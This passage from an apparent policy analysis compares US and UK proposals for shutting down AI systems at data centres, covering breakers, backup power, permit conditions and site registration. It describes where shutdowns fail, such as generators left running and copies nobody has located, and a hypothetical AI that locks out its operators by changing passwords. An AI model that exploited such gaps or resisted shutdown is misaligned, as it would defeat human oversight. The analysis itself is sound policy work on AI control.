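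### Data centers, electricity and chips

The Act puts no duties on companies for operating data centers, supplying power or making chips. At Abilene, OpenAI would have to be able to stop its models, but the Act would not require Crusoe to install a breaker or Oracle to keep the chips powered off. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting a model might be covered as a seller of AI, but not as the owner of a data center.

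This matters little when the developer controls every copy, because it can stop the model with a software command without cutting the power. It matters a lot in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical hacking case, where the firm that adapted the model would probably fall below the revenue threshold. The developer would be covered but could not reach the adapted copy, and the owner of the shared building would have no duty to help.

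Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals settle who decides on a shutdown but not how anyone would carry it out, and that criticism applies to the Act. It describes the decision and the appeals in detail but leaves the shutdown mechanism to a later DHS rule and voluntary standards. Leaving out these details is defensible for software, which changes too fast for Congress to specify, but less so for breakers and generators, which change slowly.

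At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it does not pass by then, it will expire, though he could introduce it again. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats, who will control the House from January, have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post.

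Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, could limit what states do. As introduced, it would bar them from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a summary from one of its sponsors on 19 November, a revised version would instead let states keep stricter laws, but the new text has not appeared. The original wording would probably not stop a state from regulating a data center's breakers, but it might stop a state from requiring a developer to report AI incidents as a condition of a permit.

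### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed a similar measure in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government give a minister the power to shut down data centers in an AI emergency. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, most of them Labour and two Conservative. The campaign group ControlAI, which also supports Lieu's bill, describes its work with Sobel in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

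The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026. It voted on three amendments, but not on Sobel's, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version of Sobel's amendment in the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revised version would also cover AI systems used by many people in the country or by providers of essential services, and would put duties on the companies that supply those systems.

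The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer system, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk includes large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. This is a much stricter test than the one in the American bill, under which concealment alone could be enough.

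The amendment deals with much of what Colgan and colleagues find missing. The regulations would have to require operators and AI providers to:

- install the equipment they need to obey a shutdown order
- give the minister a secure way to reach them
- hold regular emergency exercises
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting

Anyone who broke these rules could face up to two years in prison. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking or about to break them, the regulations could let officials close the premises and turn the systems off themselves. The American bill has nothing like this. A company could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation, and the minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

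However, the amendment only provides that regulations "may" create the power, so ministers could choose not to make them even if Parliament passed it. The amendment also does not specify what equipment a site would need. A regulation that required a grid breaker but did not cover the diesel generators would satisfy the wording and still leave the chips running on generator power.

### Why the British government said no

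The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on 11 September. It said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026). Its main argument was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere or someone developed it there, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026), which quotes the BBC.

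Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the British parliament's rejection of an AI off switch understandable. *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports his view that one country's off switch would not work unless AI providers and the wider infrastructure took part.

The argument against relying on British site shutdowns to stop an AI system is strong, because Britain has only a small share of the world's AI computing power. But if a dangerous system were running in a British data center, a power to shut down the site could still protect the hospitals or utilities the system was attacking, at least until another copy took over. Lord Clement-Jones's claim was also modest. He called the power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national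 security*.

The government refused a power to shut down data centers but then proposed one to investigate AI companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry. Smith's (2026) opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, calls the power very broad because the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. Smith also objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine it.

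The bill is nearly through Parliament. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would require data center operators to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Those deadlines would be much more useful to an emergency planner than the 15 days in the American bill. But operators would still have to recognise the incident, and they may not know what their customers' AI systems are doing.

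### Conditions on a permit or grid connection

A government can also prepare for a shutdown before a site opens. At that stage the developer wants permission, the builders have not yet installed the electrical equipment, and no hospital depends on the servers. Some conditions that would help with a shutdown already exist in a weaker form, mostly to protect the grid.

| Condition | Who proposes it, or something close to it | Nearest existing practice |
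|---|---|---|
| Disclose every source of power | AI Now Institute, for energy use | American air permits list diesel generators |
| Plan a shutdown that includes the generators | Sobel and Clement-Jones, in general terms | Texas can make some private plants return their output to the grid within 30 minutes |
| Install and test a local disconnect | Sobel and Clement-Jones; MIRI researchers, for controls at the site | Texas requires equipment that cuts the grid supply |
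| Name contacts who can act at any hour | Sobel and Clement-Jones, through secure channels | Grid control rooms have contacts at utilities and power plants |
| Hold shutdown drills | Sobel and Clement-Jones | GridEx, the exercise for American grid companies |
| Keep large numbers of AI chips only at registered sites | MIRI researchers | None; NERC's draft register would record large sites but not restrict chips to them |

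The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, mainly wants to protect households from higher bills and power cuts. Its *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities approve a data center's energy supply only if they keep the right to reduce or cut it in an emergency such as a heatwave. It reports that state legislators from both parties asked PJM to give new data centers only interruptible service, and that technology companies resisted. The institute also wants federal regulators to publish data centers' energy use and keep a national database of proposed sites.

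Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, can already make cryptocurrency miners cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. It also asks customers about their computing before connecting them, and can charge them more if it finds undeclared blockchain computing. A utility could similarly ask operators of AI sites whether their chips will train models, serve the public or support emergency services, and ask them to update the answer when the work changes.

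The Quebec rule would not guarantee a shutdown, because a miner with a generator could keep working. Conditions meant to help the grid can also make a site harder to shut down. Ireland requires new data centers to provide generating capacity that can run on demand. This helps the grid in a shortage, but it gives the operator a second power supply that someone would have to switch off in an AI emergency.

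A better condition would cover every source of power. Utilities often wait for an electrical inspector's approval before they turn on a new building's permanent power. The inspector could also watch the staff cut power to the chips while the grid, generators and batteries are all available, then confirm that the chips stay off. The test would cost least before the owner has paying customers.

A shutdown requirement attached to grid connections would not cover off-grid sites. Those sites still need building approval and usually an air permit, but an environmental agency can normally set conditions only about pollution, so a state legislature might have to authorise a shutdown requirement explicitly. States could also make the requirement a condition of their tax breaks, which are probably worth far more to a developer than a breaker and a yearly drill would cost. Covering sites that are already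 open would take a separate law or an agreement with the owner.

The British amendment would link both approaches by requiring ministers to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their existing powers to help sites comply.

Registration is the most ambitious condition. The MIRI researchers propose gathering AI chips in a few registered data centers so that governments could monitor a halt. A lower size threshold would give inspectors more sites to visit. NERC's draft register starts at 50 megawatts, and at Abilene's ratio of chips to power, a site just below that could hold about 230 standard racks. Such a site would be far too small to train a leading model but could run about 230 copies of a model that fits in one rack. Registration would not cover chips that smugglers had already hidden.

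### Would a shutdown power make things worse?

In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* accused the sponsors of the American bill of basing policy on science fiction. Its example was an AI system that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. Such a system would defeat a kill switch that relied on those passwords but not a breaker that a technician could open by hand, which is a reason to require such a breaker.

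Security is the more serious worry, because an attacker could gain control of a remote shutdown channel, just as one could steal a key that disables chips. Hackers have attacked safety systems before, as in 2017, when they put malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and the plant shut down. A government can avoid much of this danger by sending the order over the secure channel to staff on site, who check it and open the breakers themselves. This is slower than a remote command and fails if nobody trustworthy is there, but a hacker could not shut down fifty campuses remotely. Impostors could still send false orders, so staff would need a second way to confirm them.

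A government might also abuse the power, for instance to punish a company for criticising it. The American bill requires a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to a court, but its orders would have no expiry date. Temporary restraining orders and grid emergency orders lapse after about two weeks unless extended or renewed. A similar limit would make the American power safer without slowing the first shutdown. A shutdown under the British amendment would have no expiry date either, though a court could end it.

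False alarms would be expensive for the owner and, at a shared site, its customers. Graduated steps reduce this cost when there is time for them. The compensation in the British amendment might make operators more willing to obey an order they doubt, while the American bill provides none if the alarm turns out to be false.

Strict rules might also drive developers away. The Texas curtailment law may have given them a reason to leave the grid, which a rule covering every power supply would avoid. Moving abroad is harder to prevent. A data center takes about as long to open in the Emirates as in the United States, and a developer there would escape American breakers and inspectors. Smith raises a related concern that more regulation could lead developers to delay or withhold more AI models in Britain. They already delay or withhold 7% of releases there compared with the United States, according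 to research from GovAI.

A shutdown rule's influence on these decisions would depend mostly on whether it delayed a data center's opening. So a vague rule that each local official interpreted differently could cost developers far more than a standard one, even if it demanded less.

### Which obstacles each proposal addresses

The American bill would give an official the authority to act against the developer, and a tested disconnect would complement it by giving staff a way to stop the chips. Congress would still need to extend that authority to cover whoever runs the building. None of these proposals would reliably stop copies of a model running on hardware that nobody has identified.

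| Proposal | Locating the system | Backup power | On-site plants | Legal delay | Copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unnecessary if the developer can stop every copy | Irrelevant if the software stop works | Irrelevant if the software stop works | Shorter if the company obeys | Only those the company controls |
| British last-resort amendment | Little help | Yes, if regulations cover generators and batteries | Yes, if regulations cover them | Much shorter once regulations exist | Few outside Britain |
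| British government's inspection clause | Some help from investigations | No | No | No shutdown power | No |
| City or utility right to cut grid power | No | No | No | Shorter, but only in a grid emergency | No |
| Disclosure of power sources and contacts | Identifies the site, not the system | Shows what staff must switch off | Shows who controls them | Saves time finding people | No |
| Tested disconnect covering every supply, with drills | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
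| Large compute only at registered sites | Yes for large sites | No | No | No | Leaves fewer places to run many copies |
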